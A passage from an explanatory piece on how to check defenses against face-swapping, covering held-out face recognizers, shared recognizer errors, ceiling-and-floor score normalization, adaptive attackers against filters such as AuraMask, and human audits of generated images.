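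Most defenses are designed to lower quality scores rather than raise them, and none of these studies used protected photos. But if a score can rise while pictures get worse, it can presumably also fall while the pictures still look fine. A defense optimized for a bad score might then leave the attacker with a usable picture.

A quality score can also become unreliable when nobody is trying to fool it. AuraMask reports that training filters against face recognizers also disturbed TOPIQ, the image-quality network meant to limit visible damage. Training therefore required an additional, simpler measure based on pixels, or on SSIM for the filters trained against two recognizers.

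### Checking an optimized defense

The easiest check is to grade the defense with a held-out recognizer, one that wasn't used to develop the defense. This would have immediately exposed the weakness of AuraMask's first set of filters because it catches errors specific to the original recognizer, but it cannot catch errors that both recognizers make. For example, AdaFace and ArcFace both scored InSwapper's faces above real photos. FaceNet scored them slightly below real photos but still above MYSTIQUE's.

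A held-out recognizer does not give independent confirmation if it shares errors with the recognizer used to choose the defense. Suppose half of the error variance in the earlier example is common to both recognizers. A version chosen for scoring 3 above average on one will score about 2.25 above average on the other, with 1.5 from true protection and 0.75 from the shared error. The risk is probably smaller when the recognizers differ in architecture and training data. The team should also save the held-out recognizer for the end, because repeatedly revising the defense to improve the held-out score would make that recognizer another target.

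Real photos and photos of strangers provide a ceiling and a floor for identity scores:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On ArcFace, MYSTIQUE's position is (0.601 − 0.011) / (0.677 − 0.011) = 0.89 and InSwapper's is 1.06. A position above 1 suggests that the score no longer reflects likeness, and Cheng and colleagues leave such scores out of their ranking.

For defenses, a very low similarity score is the warning sign. Disguise, which gives the face in a photo a new identity, had an average similarity of −0.10 to the original face with one recognizer in the PerceptFace tests. Two strangers score about zero, so a negative score would mean that the new face is less like the victim's than a stranger's is, which makes little sense. AuraMask's training discourages negative scores by penalizing any similarity above or below zero.

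Checking scores against a ceiling and a floor catches only impossible scores, so it misses wrong scores that are plausible. PerceptFace's similarity of 0.03 would pass this check because it is what one would expect from a stranger's face.

Testing a defense against an adaptive opponent, who knows about it and reacts to it, can reveal that it works only against a passive attacker. AuraMask tested an opponent who applies the same filter to their own reference photo of the protected person. For three of the filters trained against two recognizers, ArcFace matched 94% to 97% of same-person photo pairs when both photos were filtered, compared with at most 23% when only one was filtered and 91% when neither was. An opponent who can identify the filter can therefore cancel its effect completely.

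Some tests described as adaptive are much easier to pass. In *FaceSwapGuard*, the adaptive attacker only blurs or compresses the protected photos. A more determined attacker might clean the photos with a diffusion model, or retrain the swapper to extract the right identity from them. If results are scored by a face recognizer, even a demanding test doesn't show whether people can still recognize the faces. PerceptFace kept working after compression, added noise and uploads to five social networks, so it would pass a durability test even though people still recognize the faces.

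Human audits can catch errors that all the recognizers share, because people look directly at a sample of the generated images. The sample should include plenty of images with low identity scores, since false successes will be among them. If one in 20 of these low-scoring images still shows a recognizable victim, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating how common such images are would take a larger sample.

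As in the study proposed earlier, the raters should ideally be acquaintances who have to name the person shown. Asking them which of two faces looks more like that person may lead them to confuse likeness with realism, as probably happened in the MYSTIQUE study. A team can also overfit a defense to human judgments. If it revises the defense until one group of raters stops recognizing the victims, it may have learned only what fools those raters. Using new raters and new victims in the final round would show whether the defense works for other people.
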